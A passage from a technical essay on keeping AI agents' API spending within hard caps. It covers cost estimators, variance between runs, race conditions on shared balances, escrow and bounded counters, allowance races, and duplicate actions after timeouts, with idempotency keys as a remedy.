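The static estimator counts the bytes in the whole request. A plain English letter takes one byte and a token usually covers several letters, so a request normally has far more bytes than tokens. For Anthropic's models, the estimator doubles the byte count because the provider may add its own text, for example when it expands the descriptions of the agent's tools.

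The adaptive estimator also uses byte length. Khan does not explain its method in the paper but provides it in the accompanying software. Direct counting first sends the request to the provider's token counter, as OpenAI's controller does, so only the reply's length remains uncertain.

| Estimator | Reserved amount relative to actual cost | Delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 6.20 times on average, 2.51 times at the median | Negligible |
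| Adaptive | 2.11 times at the median | Negligible |
| Direct counting | About 1.0 to 1.1 times | 939 to 1,749 milliseconds |

The figures for the static estimator cover 5,190 calls. The average is far above the median because some calls reserved many times what they cost. Khan also reports that calls spent 25.5 percent of the reserved money with the static estimator and 47.5 percent with the adaptive one. This is a bigger improvement than the small one between the two medians in the table.

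Suppose a request contains 4,800 bytes of text, which the provider counts as 1,200 tokens. Input costs $4 per million tokens and output costs $20. The model is allowed 250 output tokens and writes 200, so the call costs 0.88 cents. Direct counting reserves 0.98 cents, about 1.1 times the cost. The static estimator with doubling treats the input as 9,600 tokens and reserves 4.34 cents, almost five times the cost.

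Direct counting is slow for an agent that makes many short calls. In a run of 20 calls, the agent would spend 19 to 35 seconds waiting for counts. That delay may be acceptable in a long coding task but not in a conversation with a customer.

Khan warns that a company with 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would commit $3,000 a day in reservations under the static estimator. That figure is the sum of all reservations made during the day, and the company does not need $3,000 at any one time. If each session lasts five minutes and sessions are spread evenly over the day, three or four are in progress at once, and together they hold about $10. Over-reservation ties up a large amount of money only when many uses overlap or settlement is slow.

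### What the guarantee assumes

Khan's proof that spending stays under the cap rests on five assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The estimate covers all the input tokens that the provider bills | The provider adds text or changes how it divides text into tokens |
| The budget is small enough for the program to store | The number overflows |
| The billed output stays within the output limit | The provider bills hidden reasoning on top of the limit |
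| The reported charge is at least the real charge | The usage report leaves something out |
| Prices stay the same during the session | The provider raises a price |

The second is harmless, since the program can store budgets of up to about $92 trillion. The first matters more. In the worst case that Khan observed, a request with nested tool descriptions, the provider billed 1.88 times the original estimate, so the doubled estimate covered the bill with about 6 percent to spare. A Python simulation with a cruder estimator spent 168 percent of the cap on requests with tools to an Anthropic model, although it also checked the budget before each call.

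Khan simulated a provider that reported half the real usage to see what happens when the fourth assumption fails. Of 1,000 sessions, 666 exceeded the cap. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 138 percent. Checking the record against the provider's true bill after every three calls cut that average to 23 percent. A system that never returns money avoids the problem but wastes most of the budget, as did the one that deducted $4 for every five-cent call.

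### Hidden reasoning tokens

The third assumption does not hold for reasoning models, whose hidden reasoning Khan puts at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. If a 250-token limit covered only the answer, the system would reserve half a cent for output at $20 per million tokens. Hidden reasoning 50 times as long as that limit would cost another 25 cents.

Khan's exclusion of reasoning models now looks too strict for at least one provider. Reasoning tokens count towards the output total, and OpenAI's controller reserves money only for the output limit, so it treats that limit as covering reasoning too. If the provider enforces the limit that way, a call to a reasoning model has a maximum price. The customer still risks paying for a call in which the model uses up its allowance on reasoning and stops before it has answered.

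Anthropic has a separate setting for the number of reasoning tokens, which a system can add to its reservation. Khan gives an example with 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million, which cost about 1.5 cents. The paper reserves 15 cents for them, converted from its own units. This error doesn't risk exceeding the cap, but the system would refuse a call that an agent with 10 cents left could easily afford.

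Other settings specify a level of effort, such as low or high, instead of a number of tokens. Khan groups these with the numerical limits, but a system cannot reserve an amount for "low". In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) tested such a setting with Kimi K3, a language model, and found that typical spending per run rose from 12 cents at low effort to 56 cents at maximum. The setting can lower the average cost, but it is little help in predicting the cost of the most expensive run.

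### The same task at different prices

Even if every call has a maximum price, the cost of a whole run depends on what the agent does. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models four times each on 500 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. On average, the most expensive of the four runs on a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem.

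Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest runs to the next cheapest, then levelled off as cost increased. In the expensive runs, the agents often reopened and re-edited the same files. A high cost can therefore mean that a run is going badly, which is a reason to check during the run as well as after it.

Smékal studied only five tasks from the same collection, but in more depth, with 2,700 runs. Each task had twelve descriptions, ranging from a raw error message to the full solution, and three levels of effort. The agent ran every combination 15 times. Within one combination, costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34, so about two thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the usual amount. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the factor of two that Bai and colleagues found.

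Cutting a full description down to a short user story raised the cost of a run by 30 percent on average, and by 115 percent on one task. None of the descriptions noticeably changed the relative spread in cost between repeated runs, so a better description did not make the cost more predictable.

### Predicting the cost of a run

Bai and colleagues had each model inspect the code and estimate its own token use before starting work. The estimates were only weakly related to actual use, with a correlation of at most 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. They were also consistently too low, so a reservation based on them would be too small. Two of the models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task, though GPT-5.2 spent less than 6 percent as much.

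A trial run makes the prediction more accurate. Smékal predicted the cost of a new task under 32 other combinations of description and effort. With data from only the other four tasks, the median error was 161 percent. One trial run on the new task, which cost 11 cents, reduced it to 36 percent. The operator would still have to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to cover the actual cost in 90 percent of cases, and ten trial runs lowered that multiplier only to 1.7. These figures concern the average cost of each combination, so a single run can still exceed the allowance by chance. A trial run is useful only for tasks the agent will repeat, since a one-time task is finished after the trial.

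*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) instead updates a forecast as the run proceeds. Its predictor, trained on recorded runs by six language models, accounts for the growing context, which is billed again with each call.

The predictor gives a range that should contain the final token count 90 percent of the time. In repeated runs of the same tasks, the range given at the start contained the final count 82 percent of the time and was on average about 750,000 tokens wide. Ranges given after completed calls contained it 91 percent of the time and were half as wide. Before a run began, the predictor was on average slightly less accurate than the best of the four methods it was compared with, and its advantage came from updating the forecast during the run.

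Ouyang and colleagues also replayed 288 recorded runs to test using the forecasts to decide when to stop a run. This method would have used 21 percent fewer tokens than a fixed budget, with as many runs reaching their recorded end. The replay did not check whether those runs had solved their tasks.

None of these forecasts is reliable enough to replace a maximum where a hard cap applies. They can help an operator decide whether to start a run, how much to grant it at first, and when to ask a person whether to continue.

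### Overshoot against false refusal

If no maximum is available, the operator has to choose a safety margin. Suppose the agent has $10 and wants to start eight runs at once. The median run costs $1, and costs vary by Smékal's factor of 1.34, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Together, the eight runs would cost about $8.35 on average, so they would normally fit within the $10.

| Reserved per run | Chance that a run costs more | Runs allowed at once | Runs refused |
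|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 50% | 8 | 0 |
| $1.50 | 8% | 6 | 2 |
| $2.00 | 1% | 5 | 3 |
| $3.00 | Less than 0.01% | 3 | 5 |

Any run that costs more than its reservation can push spending past the cap. Tripling the reservation almost eliminates that risk, but the system then refuses five runs that would probably have fit, at least until the first ones settle. The last column is fairly reliable, but the second assumes that costs follow a bell curve. Under that curve, a run that costs 30 times the usual amount would practically never occur, yet Bai and colleagues observed differences of that size. Even the $3 reservation therefore can't guarantee that spending stays within a hard cap.

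When Khan raised the static estimator's margin from 1 to 3 on one task, the share of reserved money that was spent fell from 60 to 30 percent. None of the 75 runs exceeded the cap, even at the lowest margin, so the wider margins brought no benefit on this task. They would have mattered for the request that the provider billed at 1.88 times the estimate.

When calls run one after another, a wide margin does less damage because each settlement returns the excess before the next call. The money left over at the end is therefore less than one reservation. In a trial with a five-cent cap, Khan's system allowed 22 of 40 tasks and refused 18, after spending 4.04 cents. All 40 would have cost about 7.3 cents, so most of the refusals were correct. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost, but the system reserved more than five times that cost for each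 task. With the agent's $10, the same leftover would be about a thousandth of the budget, rather than a fifth.

### A ceiling that the provider enforces

A provider could remove most of the uncertainty by accepting a maximum price with each request. If the agent's system set a maximum of 40 cents and the provider never charged more, the system could reserve 40 cents without estimating the cost. Added text, hidden reasoning and price changes could no longer push spending over the cap. Of Khan's five assumptions, the system would still need the one about the size of the stored number and, if it returns unspent money, the one about truthful usage reports.

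Current controls limit only some of these costs. An output limit restricts the tokens a model writes, but not the fee for a web search. Project-wide spending limits cover more kinds of cost. Khan considers them stronger than a customer's own checks because the customer's code cannot bypass them. However, OpenAI says that its project limits may not take effect immediately, and they cannot cap one agent's spending at $10.

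When a tool buys from other companies, the ceiling has to cover the whole chain of purchases. A research tool that promises to charge at most 40 cents must either limit its own purchases or pay the excess itself. This moves the risk to the seller, who can see the costs as they arise, but the seller may charge more to cover that risk.

If the cost of each call had a ceiling, a system could reserve that amount before nearly every purchase an agent makes and keep the agent's total spending within $10. The user would still not know in advance whether $10 is enough to finish the task.

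## What happens when several uses draw on one balance

An agent can spend $12 from a balance of $10 if two $6 lookups overlap, even when its system knows the exact price in advance. Overlapping calls are common with agents because a model can request several tool calls at once, and a coordinator can run several sub-agents side by side.

Suppose calls A and B arrive together. For each call, the system reads the balance, compares it with the price and writes the new balance.

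| Step | Call A | Call B | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $10 | | $10 |
| 2 | | Reads $10 | $10 |
| 3 | Passes, since 10 ≥ 6 | | $10 |
| 4 | | Passes, since 10 ≥ 6 | $10 |
| 5 | Writes 10 − 6 = $4 | | $4 |
| 6 | | Writes 10 − 6 = $4 | $4 |

The agent has spent $12 and the record shows $4 left. It can now buy a $3 lookup, which would bring its total spending to $15.

Two separate errors occurred here. The check for B counted money that the system was about to spend on A, and the write for B erased the deduction for A. The second error is a lost update. A system can avoid it by having the database subtract $6 from the current balance instead of writing $4. The balance then goes from $10 to $4 to -$2. The agent has still spent $12, but the record is accurate, so the system refuses the next call.

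Over a long run, lost updates can cause much larger overdrafts than outdated checks. Suppose at most k calls overlap and each costs p. If the system records every deduction, the balance was at least p when it checked the last call it allowed, and at most k − 1 other calls had not yet been deducted. The overdraft is therefore at most (k − 1) × p. With lost updates, the error can grow with every collision. If $1 calls keep colliding in pairs, each pair costs $2 but lowers the recorded balance by only $1, so the agent can spend $20 from a balance of $10. If k calls collide every time, it can spend k times its balance.

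An atomic check and debit removes both errors:

1. For call A, the system finds $10, allows the call and writes $4. No other request can read or change the balance in the meantime.
2. For call B, the system finds $4 and refuses.

Spending is $6 and the balance is $4, which add up to $10. If B had come first, the system would have refused A. Atomicity keeps the total correct, but the order of arrival determines which call goes through, even if the later one matters more to the task.

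A programmer can make the step atomic by locking the record, or by giving the database one instruction that subtracts $6 only if the balance is at least $6. The program can also write $4 only if the balance is still the $10 it read. With this last method, the write for B fails, and the program reads the balance again, finds $4 and refuses the call.

### Two calls on one phone card

Atomic steps do not help if the rule keeps its count in the wrong place. Under the phone card rule from Park and colleagues, the system works out the permitted minutes when a call begins, counts the minutes used, and lowers the balance only when the call ends. Take a card with $10, a price of 10 cents a minute, and the corrected comparison that stops a call at exactly 100 minutes. If a second call starts half an hour into the first, the card pays for both in full:

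| Minutes since the first call began | First call | Second call | Balance on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts with 100 minutes | | $10 |
| 30 | Has used 30 minutes | Starts with 100 minutes | $10 |
| 100 | Ends and costs $10 | Has used 70 minutes | $0 |
| 130 | | Ends and costs $10 | −$10 |

The callers talked for 200 minutes on a card that held enough credit for 100. Ten overlapping calls could use $100. Making every check and update in the table atomic would not prevent this overspending, because nothing reduces the balance while the first call is in progress.

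The rule lists both temporary values as attributes of the subject, so a programmer might store one pair for the cardholder instead of one pair for each call. This would cause the opposite error, overcharging. Two calls that start together add to the same count, which reaches 100 after 50 minutes and stops both. Together they have used $10 worth of time, as they should, but when each call ends, the system multiplies the shared count by the price and deducts $10, for a total of $20.

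The system can fix the rule by deducting 10 cents from the card's balance in one atomic step before each minute begins. Two simultaneous calls would then share the 100 minutes. The system could also reserve small amounts of the balance for each call, as telecom operators do. A temporary count is still fine for a limit on one use, such as a maximum of 30 minutes per call.

An agent system has the same problem as the phone card if each run loads the user's monthly balance when it starts and keeps its own tally until it ends. Five simultaneous runs could then each spend the full balance.

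### Three sub-agents and one counter

Khan tested what happens when three sub-agents draw on one budget at the same time. Each tried to make one call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. In the first four versions below, a call cost $0.00023 and the program estimated $0.00031 in advance. Khan ran each version 30 times.

| Version | Cap | Sub-agents allowed | Average spending | Runs over the cap |
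|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python counter without a lock | $0.00060 | 3 of 3 | $0.00069 | 30 of 30 |
| Python counter with a lock and reservations | $0.00060 | 1 of 3 | $0.00023 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget split into three shares | $0.00060 | 0 of 3 | $0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget split into three shares | $0.00100 | 3 of 3 | $0.00069 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust counter with a lock and reservations | $0.00060 | 1 of 3 | $0.00001 | 0 of 30 |

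The counter without a lock checked the budget before each call and recorded the cost afterwards. While the first sub-agent waited for the model's answer, the program switched to the second and then the third, and all three passed the check before any had recorded a cost. Together they spent 15 percent more than the cap.

At the lower cap, splitting the budget prevented overspending because every sub-agent was refused. Each share was $0.00020, less than both the estimated and the actual cost of a call, although the whole budget would have covered two calls. At the higher cap, each share was about $0.00033, and all three sub-agents finished.

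The locked counter also refused a call that would have fit under the cap. Two reservations total $0.00062, slightly over the cap, but the two calls would have cost only $0.00046. Once the first call had settled, a second reservation would have brought the total to $0.00054, so a refused sub-agent could have succeeded by waiting and asking again. The last version in the table spent less because it used a much shorter prompt, which Khan acknowledges makes the comparison less exact.

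Khan set the model's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers, so the 30 runs of each version were nearly identical. As Khan notes, the split between 30 of 30 and 0 of 30 therefore shows how the error arises, but not how often it would occur in practice. When Khan varied the cap, the unlocked counter overspent only if the three calls together cost more than the cap, so a developer who tested it with a generous budget would never see the fault.

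There is some evidence that it also occurs outside the laboratory. Khan collected 110 reports of budget failures and missing budget controls from the public issue trackers of agent software and assigned 11 of them to this pattern. The number is approximate because a second reader who sorted the same reports agreed only moderately with Khan's categories.

Khan's Rust package uses affine types to reject the unlocked pattern at compile time, but the locked Python counter was just as safe once it was written correctly. In another trial, four sub-agents shared a pool of five cents through a lock. They made 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls and spent four cents in total, so the lock protected the cap but did not divide the money evenly.

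### Vouchers and stock in web shops

Overlapping requests have caused losses in ordinary commercial software too, sometimes because an attacker sent them on purpose. In March 2014, a thief sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, and moved more coins out of several accounts than they held. The thief took all the coins that the exchange kept online, and Flexcoin closed.

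Warszawski and Bailis (2017), in *ACIDRain*, looked for the same kind of fault in twelve open-source programs for running online shops, which about two million websites used at the time. Two of the faults they looked for concern balances of the kind discussed here. One involves gift vouchers, which are small prepaid balances, and the other involves a product's stock count, which falls by one with each sale.

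Nine of the twelve programs offered vouchers, and in eight of those a customer could use a voucher beyond its limit by checking out several times at once. Nine programs could also sell stock without counting it properly. Of the other three, one protected its stock count, one had a stock feature that did not work, and one needed an outside shipping service before its stock feature could be tested. Five programs let customers receive goods they had not paid for. In total, the programs had 22 of these faults, and only one program had none.

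Most of these programs used a database that offers transactions, which group several operations so that the database carries out all of them or none. Two further choices determine whether a transaction also keeps other requests from interfering, though programmers often assume that every transaction does.

- The transaction has to include both the check and the update. In 17 of the 22 cases it did not, or there was no transaction at all, so no database setting could have prevented the fault.
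- The database has to isolate transactions from one another strongly enough. The other five faults arose because the default setting was too weak. At the strictest setting, two of the four database systems that Warszawski and Bailis considered would have prevented all five, and the other two would have prevented four.

Suppose a bank account holds $100, and a program handles each withdrawal by reading the balance, checking it and writing the new one, all inside a transaction. With a common default database setting, two simultaneous requests can still withdraw $99 each.

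Locks failed when programmers placed them badly. One shop program read the stock count before locking the record, so it relied on a number that could have changed. Another used the lock correctly, but only when stock was low, which left it open to a large burst of orders. The program without faults locked its stock records properly. For vouchers, it checked the limit before marking a voucher as used, again afterwards, and a third time near the end of the checkout. Collisions could still happen, but they made the checkout fail. This works for a shop because it can cancel an order before completing it, but a check after an agent's paid call comes too late to save the money.

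Warszawski and Bailis tested copies they had installed themselves, so they did not establish how many live shops were vulnerable. For eight of the 22 faults, they also slowed the database connection by 200 milliseconds, which made overlaps easier to produce. Still, when they reported the stock fault in one program, one of its users replied that a product's stock count had fallen to minus 14 on a live site with 18 front-end servers.

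The developers of one program disagreed that this needed fixing. They said they preferred to allow simultaneous use of a voucher because customers would dislike a failed checkout. This is defensible if the simultaneous use is accidental and the voucher is worth a few dollars. It is much harder to defend if someone does it deliberately, since they can use the same voucher to pay for many orders.

Ordinary testing rarely finds these faults, because a tester usually makes one request at a time. Warszawski and Bailis therefore recorded a single user's database operations and used software to calculate which of them could interfere if they overlapped. The software flagged a median of 726 pairs of operations per shop program, or 37 after they narrowed the search to the values that mattered. Chen, Kwon and Lee argue in *RACEDB* that existing tools often fall short because an application's own logic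 interacts with the database in complicated ways, and they describe a later detector that takes more account of that logic.

### Finding the rules that must not overlap

Handling one request at a time would be safest, but an agent that wanted to read a file would then have to wait for an unrelated payment. In *Concurrent Enforcement of Usage Control Policies*, a 2008 paper based on UCON, Janicke and colleagues use static analysis to find the dependencies between policies before the system runs. The system can then enforce independent policies at the same time, but not policies that depend on each other.

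Two rules depend on each other if one changes an attribute that the other reads or changes. Four possible rules for an agent show how this works:

| Rule | Attributes it reads | Attributes it changes | Must not overlap with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a lookup if the balance covers it | Balance | Balance | Another purchase, or the choice of a model |
| Use the expensive model if the balance is above $5 | Balance | None | A purchase |
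| Send an e-mail if the quota allows it | E-mail quota | E-mail quota | Another e-mail |
| Read a file if the agent's clearance is high enough | Clearance | None | None of these rules |

Two requests under the same rule can conflict, as the two $6 calls did, but two requests to use the expensive model do not, since neither changes the balance. If the operator later charged one cent for every e-mail, the e-mail rule would also change the balance, and the system would have to avoid processing an e-mail and a purchase at the same time.

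A static analysis cannot determine from the rules alone whether two future purchases will come from the same user, so it has to treat them as a possible conflict. The running system can then use a separate lock for each user's balance. The analysis will also miss a conflict if the rules use two names, such as "team budget" and "user credit", for the same account.

The analysis shows which rules conflict, but the designer still has to decide how long to keep them from running at the same time. For a prepaid lookup, it is enough to block other uses while the system checks and changes the balance. The phone card rule does not change the balance until the call ends, so a second call would have to wait until the first caller had hung up and paid.

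### One record for many servers

A lock inside a program protects a balance only from other requests to that program. Suppose an operator runs the agent's software on two servers, and each has its own copy of the $10 balance and its own lock. Each server correctly allows one $6 call, and the agent spends $12.

The simplest remedy is a single authority, one server or database record that holds the balance and that every other server must consult before allowing a paid call. The proof for prepaid balances then applies again. This adds a delay to each request, which can be a tenth of a second or more if the authority is on another continent. When the authority is unreachable, no other server can safely allow a call.

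The authority must also release its lock quickly. If each check and debit takes five milliseconds, the authority can handle 200 charges a second. If it kept the record locked during a two-second model call, it could handle only one every two seconds.

Database designers met this problem long before language models. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) considered transactions that take a long time, for example because they wait for a person or a distant computer. Databases usually locked a record until the transaction finished, which blocked everyone else. An earlier method, Fast Path, avoided the long lock by checking the quantity twice, first when the program asked for it and again when the change took effect at the end. The second check could fail, so a program could do all its work and then have to abandon it. For an agent's call, the system would discover that there was no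 money to pay the provider only after the provider had done the work.

O'Neil's method sets the quantity aside when the program requests it. The system grants the request only if it can guarantee that the change will still be possible later, whichever other pending changes succeed and in whatever order. It can do this by tracking the lowest and highest values the balance could have and checking that the requested amount is no more than the lowest.

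In the following example, the agent starts with $10 and the balance must not fall below zero.

| Event | Lowest possible balance | Highest possible balance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 | $10 |
| Call A sets aside $4 | $6 | $10 |
| The user begins a $5 top-up, which is still pending | $6 | $15 |
| Call B sets aside $6 | $0 | $15 |
| Call C asks for $1 and the system refuses | $0 | $15 |
| The top-up succeeds | $5 | $15 |
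| Call A fails and costs nothing | $9 | $15 |
| Call B succeeds and costs $6 | $9 | $9 |

The system refuses call C because the top-up might fail while A and B both succeed, which would leave nothing for C. There turns out to be enough money, so this is a false refusal, but the system could have avoided it only by risking a call that the balance couldn't cover. When no change is pending, the two values are equal again, and the $9 is the original $10 plus $5 minus $6.

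If all pending changes are payments, the method works like the reservations described earlier, and the lowest possible balance is the cap minus recorded spending and reservations. O'Neil's range also handles incoming money, and keeps the agent from spending a top-up or refund before it arrives. The system needs a lock only while it sets an amount aside. After that, many calls can run at once, and a call that waits an hour for human approval ties up $4 instead of the whole account.

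The method also helps with a purchase that draws on balances held by two servers, such as a team's budget and a project's budget. Each server first sets its part aside. Once both have done so, the purchase can go ahead without either balance falling short. If one message arrives late, other purchases can still use the rest of both balances.

### A share for every server

With escrow, a request must still reach the server that holds the record. In 2015, Balegas and colleagues removed that requirement for most requests with the bounded counter, a number that several servers can change without pushing it past a limit. The servers divide the balance in advance, and each can spend its share without contacting any other server. Total spending cannot exceed the balance because the shares add up to it.

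Suppose four servers divide the agent's $10 equally, and the agent now makes calls that cost $2 each:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Server 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| Spent on one call | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| Remainder | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $2.00 |

The remaining $2 would pay for a fifth call, which a single authority would have allowed, but no server has enough left to allow it. In general, each server can be left with almost the price of one call, so n servers can leave almost n times that price unused. None of the four servers could allow a $6 lookup, even before the agent had spent anything.

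The servers can recover stranded money by transferring it. If servers 2, 3 and 4 each send their 50 cents to server 1, it has $2 and can allow the fifth call. Each server calculates what it may still spend as follows:

own share = amount granted + amount received − amount given away − amount spent

For server 1 after the transfers, this is $2.50 + $1.50 − $0 − $2.00 = $2.00. A server deducts a transfer from its own share before the other server can use the money, so they can never both spend it. If the transfer message is slow, neither can use the money for a short time.

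The servers regularly exchange their records of transfers and spending. Only one server may add to each entry, and entries never decrease, so when two copies of an entry differ, the larger number is newer. The servers can therefore combine their records in any order and reach the same result.

Shares work best when there are many small payments and a large balance. If $10,000 is divided among four servers and each call costs five cents, less than 20 cents in total can be left in shares too small to pay for a call, and a server rarely needs to request a transfer. Shares work badly for a few large payments, or when most of the agents use the same server and exhaust its share while the other servers' shares go unused. A one-time approval cannot be divided, so one server has to hold it and the others have to send their requests to that server.

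During a network failure, a server with money left in its share can keep serving its agents, but one whose share is empty has to wait for the connection to return. Under a single authority, servers that lose contact with the authority cannot keep serving their agents.

### Changing an allowance while it is in use

All these methods assume that the competing changes are additions and subtractions, which give the same result in any order. But administrators often replace the balance outright. Suppose the agent has $4 left and the operator wants to add $10. A script reads $4 and calculates $14. Before the script writes the result, the agent buys a $3 lookup, which reduces the balance to $1. The script then writes $14 instead of the correct $11, so the balance no longer reflects the $3 purchase.

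ERC-20, a widely used standard for digital currencies on the Ethereum blockchain, has a well-known version of this problem. A coin owner can approve another account to spend up to a set number of those coins, called the allowance. Each payment lowers the allowance, and a second approval replaces whatever remains with a new figure.

Suppose Alice has approved an allowance of $10 for an account that her agent controls, and now wants to limit its total spending to $6. She sends an approval for $6. Other users can usually see a change on Ethereum before it takes effect, and someone who offers a higher fee can often get ahead of it. The following can then happen:

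1. The account sees Alice's pending change and quickly spends the full $10. The allowance is now zero.
2. Alice's change takes effect and sets the allowance to $6.
3. The account spends another $6, for a total of $16.

Alice tried to lower the limit, but her change let the account spend more than if she had left the limit alone. The blockchain carried out each step atomically and in a definite order. The problem arose because Alice had based her instruction on an allowance that no longer existed when the instruction took effect.

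The standard advises applications to set an allowance to zero before setting it to a new amount. This helps only if Alice checks whether the account has spent the old allowance before she sets the new one. If the account spends its $10 first, the allowance is zero both before and after her change, so she has to look at the record of payments to learn that the money is gone. If she approves $6 without checking, the account can again spend $16 in total.

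Other instructions make the outcome depend less on timing. The table shows the most the account can spend in total, for different amounts spent before Alice's change takes effect.

| Alice's instruction | It spends nothing first | It spends $3 first | It spends $10 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the allowance to $6 | $6 | $9 | $16 |
| Lower the allowance by $4 | $6 | $6 | $10 |
| Set the allowance to $6 only if it is still $10 | $6 | $10 | $10 |
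| Set the cap to $6 and leave the record of spending alone | $6 | $6 | $10 |

In the last column, the account has already spent $10, so nothing can bring the total below that. Lowering the allowance by $4 then fails because none of it is left. The third instruction also fails if the account has spent anything, and the old limit stays in force until Alice checks the new figure and tries again.

The fourth instruction requires a system that stores the cap and the spending as two numbers, as Dakota's redesigned mandates do. This instruction is usually the best choice for an agent's budget, because the operator changes only the cap and the system changes only the spending, so neither can overwrite the other's changes. An ERC-20 allowance combines both in one number. Park and colleagues leave administrators' changes outside their model, so UCON has no rule for when such a change conflicts with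 a system update.

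## What happens when an update is lost or repeated

Locks, escrow and shares keep simultaneous uses from spending the same money, but they depend on every update reaching the record exactly once. A crash or a broken connection can prevent that. When the agent with $10 buys a $6 lookup, the seller runs the lookup on its own computers, and the agent's system changes the balance on a different computer. A failure can occur between these two steps.

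### Why neither order is safe

| Order | Effect of a crash between the steps | Stored balance | Real spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct, then buy | The agent pays for nothing | $4 | $0 |
| Buy, then deduct | The agent gets a free lookup | $10 | $6 |

Extra notes such as "about to buy" and "bought" don't solve the problem, because the purchase still happens between two of them. A crash just before the purchase and a crash just after it leave the same notes on the disk, so the system has to treat both cases alike after restarting. If it keeps the charge and does nothing more, the agent may have paid for nothing. If it returns the money, the agent may have had a free lookup. If it repeats the purchase, the agent may have bought the lookup twice.

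If the action and the record are in the same database, one transaction can carry out both or neither, which removes the dilemma. For example, a system can delete a row from the operator's own database and lower a deletion quota in one transaction. But this does not work for outside sellers, mail servers and model providers, which do not take part in the operator's transactions. Zhang and colleagues left failed updates to standard logging and recovery, but an operator cannot tell from its own log whether a seller acted.

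If crashes repeat, buying before deducting can overspend without limit. Suppose a bug crashes the program right after every purchase, and the operator's software restarts it automatically. If the program buys first, the balance is still $10 after each restart, so it buys another lookup. If it deducts first, the balance is $4 after the first crash, and the program refuses the next purchase. A hard cap therefore requires deducting or reserving first, at the risk of charging for a lookup that was never bought.

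### When no answer comes back

The system can be left in the same doubt without crashing:

1. It reserves $6 and sends the purchase request.
2. It waits 60 seconds, receives no answer and gives up.
3. It now has to decide whether to release the $6 and whether to try again.

Li (2026) points out in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that a timeout looks the same whether the request failed, succeeded or is still on its way.

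| What happened to the request | Result of releasing the $6 without a retry | Result of a retry |
|---|---|---|
| It never reached the seller | The record is correct | One lookup |
| The seller did the work, but the answer got lost | The record omits $6 of spending | Two lookups |
| It is still on its way | The record will omit $6 of spending | Two lookups, one of them later |

An agent can ask the seller for a list of purchases and retry only if the lookup is missing. This works if the answer got lost, but not if the request is still on its way. Li proves that no amount of checking is enough unless the delay has a known limit:

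1. Suppose the seller never receives the request. To finish the task, the agent must send it again at some point, say within a time T after the timeout.
2. Now suppose the original request is only slow. It takes effect later than T plus the time a new purchase needs to appear on the list.
3. Until the purchase appears, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen in the first step. It therefore sends the request again, and the seller carries out both.

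If every request takes effect within a known time or not at all, the agent can wait that long before checking, but few services publish such a limit.

Li also tested nine language models on simulated services for billing, mail, support tickets and similar work. The test software caused faults at chosen moments and kept a ledger of what each service had really done. There were 25,930 trials in all. In the main experiment, the six strongest models, under instructions to perform each action exactly once, duplicated actions at these rates:

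| Fault | Trials with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its answer got lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The models usually checked before retrying, which explains the low rate in the first row. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing and the retry created a duplicate. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the request caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them had timed their wait from the error to let the list catch up, but the original request had not yet taken effect.

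The strongest models duplicated a larger share of actions when they could check an up-to-date list (28 percent) than when they could not check at all (13 percent). When they could not check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had really happened, but a real operator would often know less.

Li chose the faults and delays, so the percentages do not measure how often agents duplicate actions in practice. The impossibility proof does not depend on those choices.

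### Retries that charge twice

The agent does not have to decide on a retry for one to happen. Suppose the library that sends its requests repeats any request that times out:

1. The system reserves $6, and the library sends the purchase.
2. The seller does the work, but the answer gets lost.
3. The library sends the same purchase again, and the seller does the work again.
4. The system receives one answer and settles one reservation. It records $4 left, although the agent has spent $12.

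The reservation rule assumed one purchase for each reservation. If the system reserved money for every attempt, it would refuse the second one, because only $4 was left. In Li's trials with four models, automatic retries by the client reduced the share of trials in which every action happened exactly once from 72 to 50 percent. The client's library repeated the request before the model received any error.

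An idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request and reuses for every retry, makes such a repetition harmless. The service carries out the request once and answers any repetition with the first result, even if the original request arrives after the retry. The client can then keep retrying until it gets an answer, and the system settles only one reservation. In Li's simulated billing service, modelled on Stripe's, a request that reuses a key with different details fails, so an agent can't change the amount under an old key.

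At first, only two of the eleven kinds of request that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key. When Li extended keys to all eleven, the agents used the keys in 98 percent of the trials with faults, and the share of trials with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. Using keys was also faster than waiting. For requests that were still on their way when the client gave up, the next table gives the share of trials in which every action happened exactly once and the average simulated length of a trial.

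| Approach | Delay of 90 seconds | Random delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides, mostly without keys | 39%, 2.9 minutes | 34%, 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99%, 6.2 minutes | 67%, 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available for every request | 91%, 0.9 minutes | 92%, 0.9 minutes |

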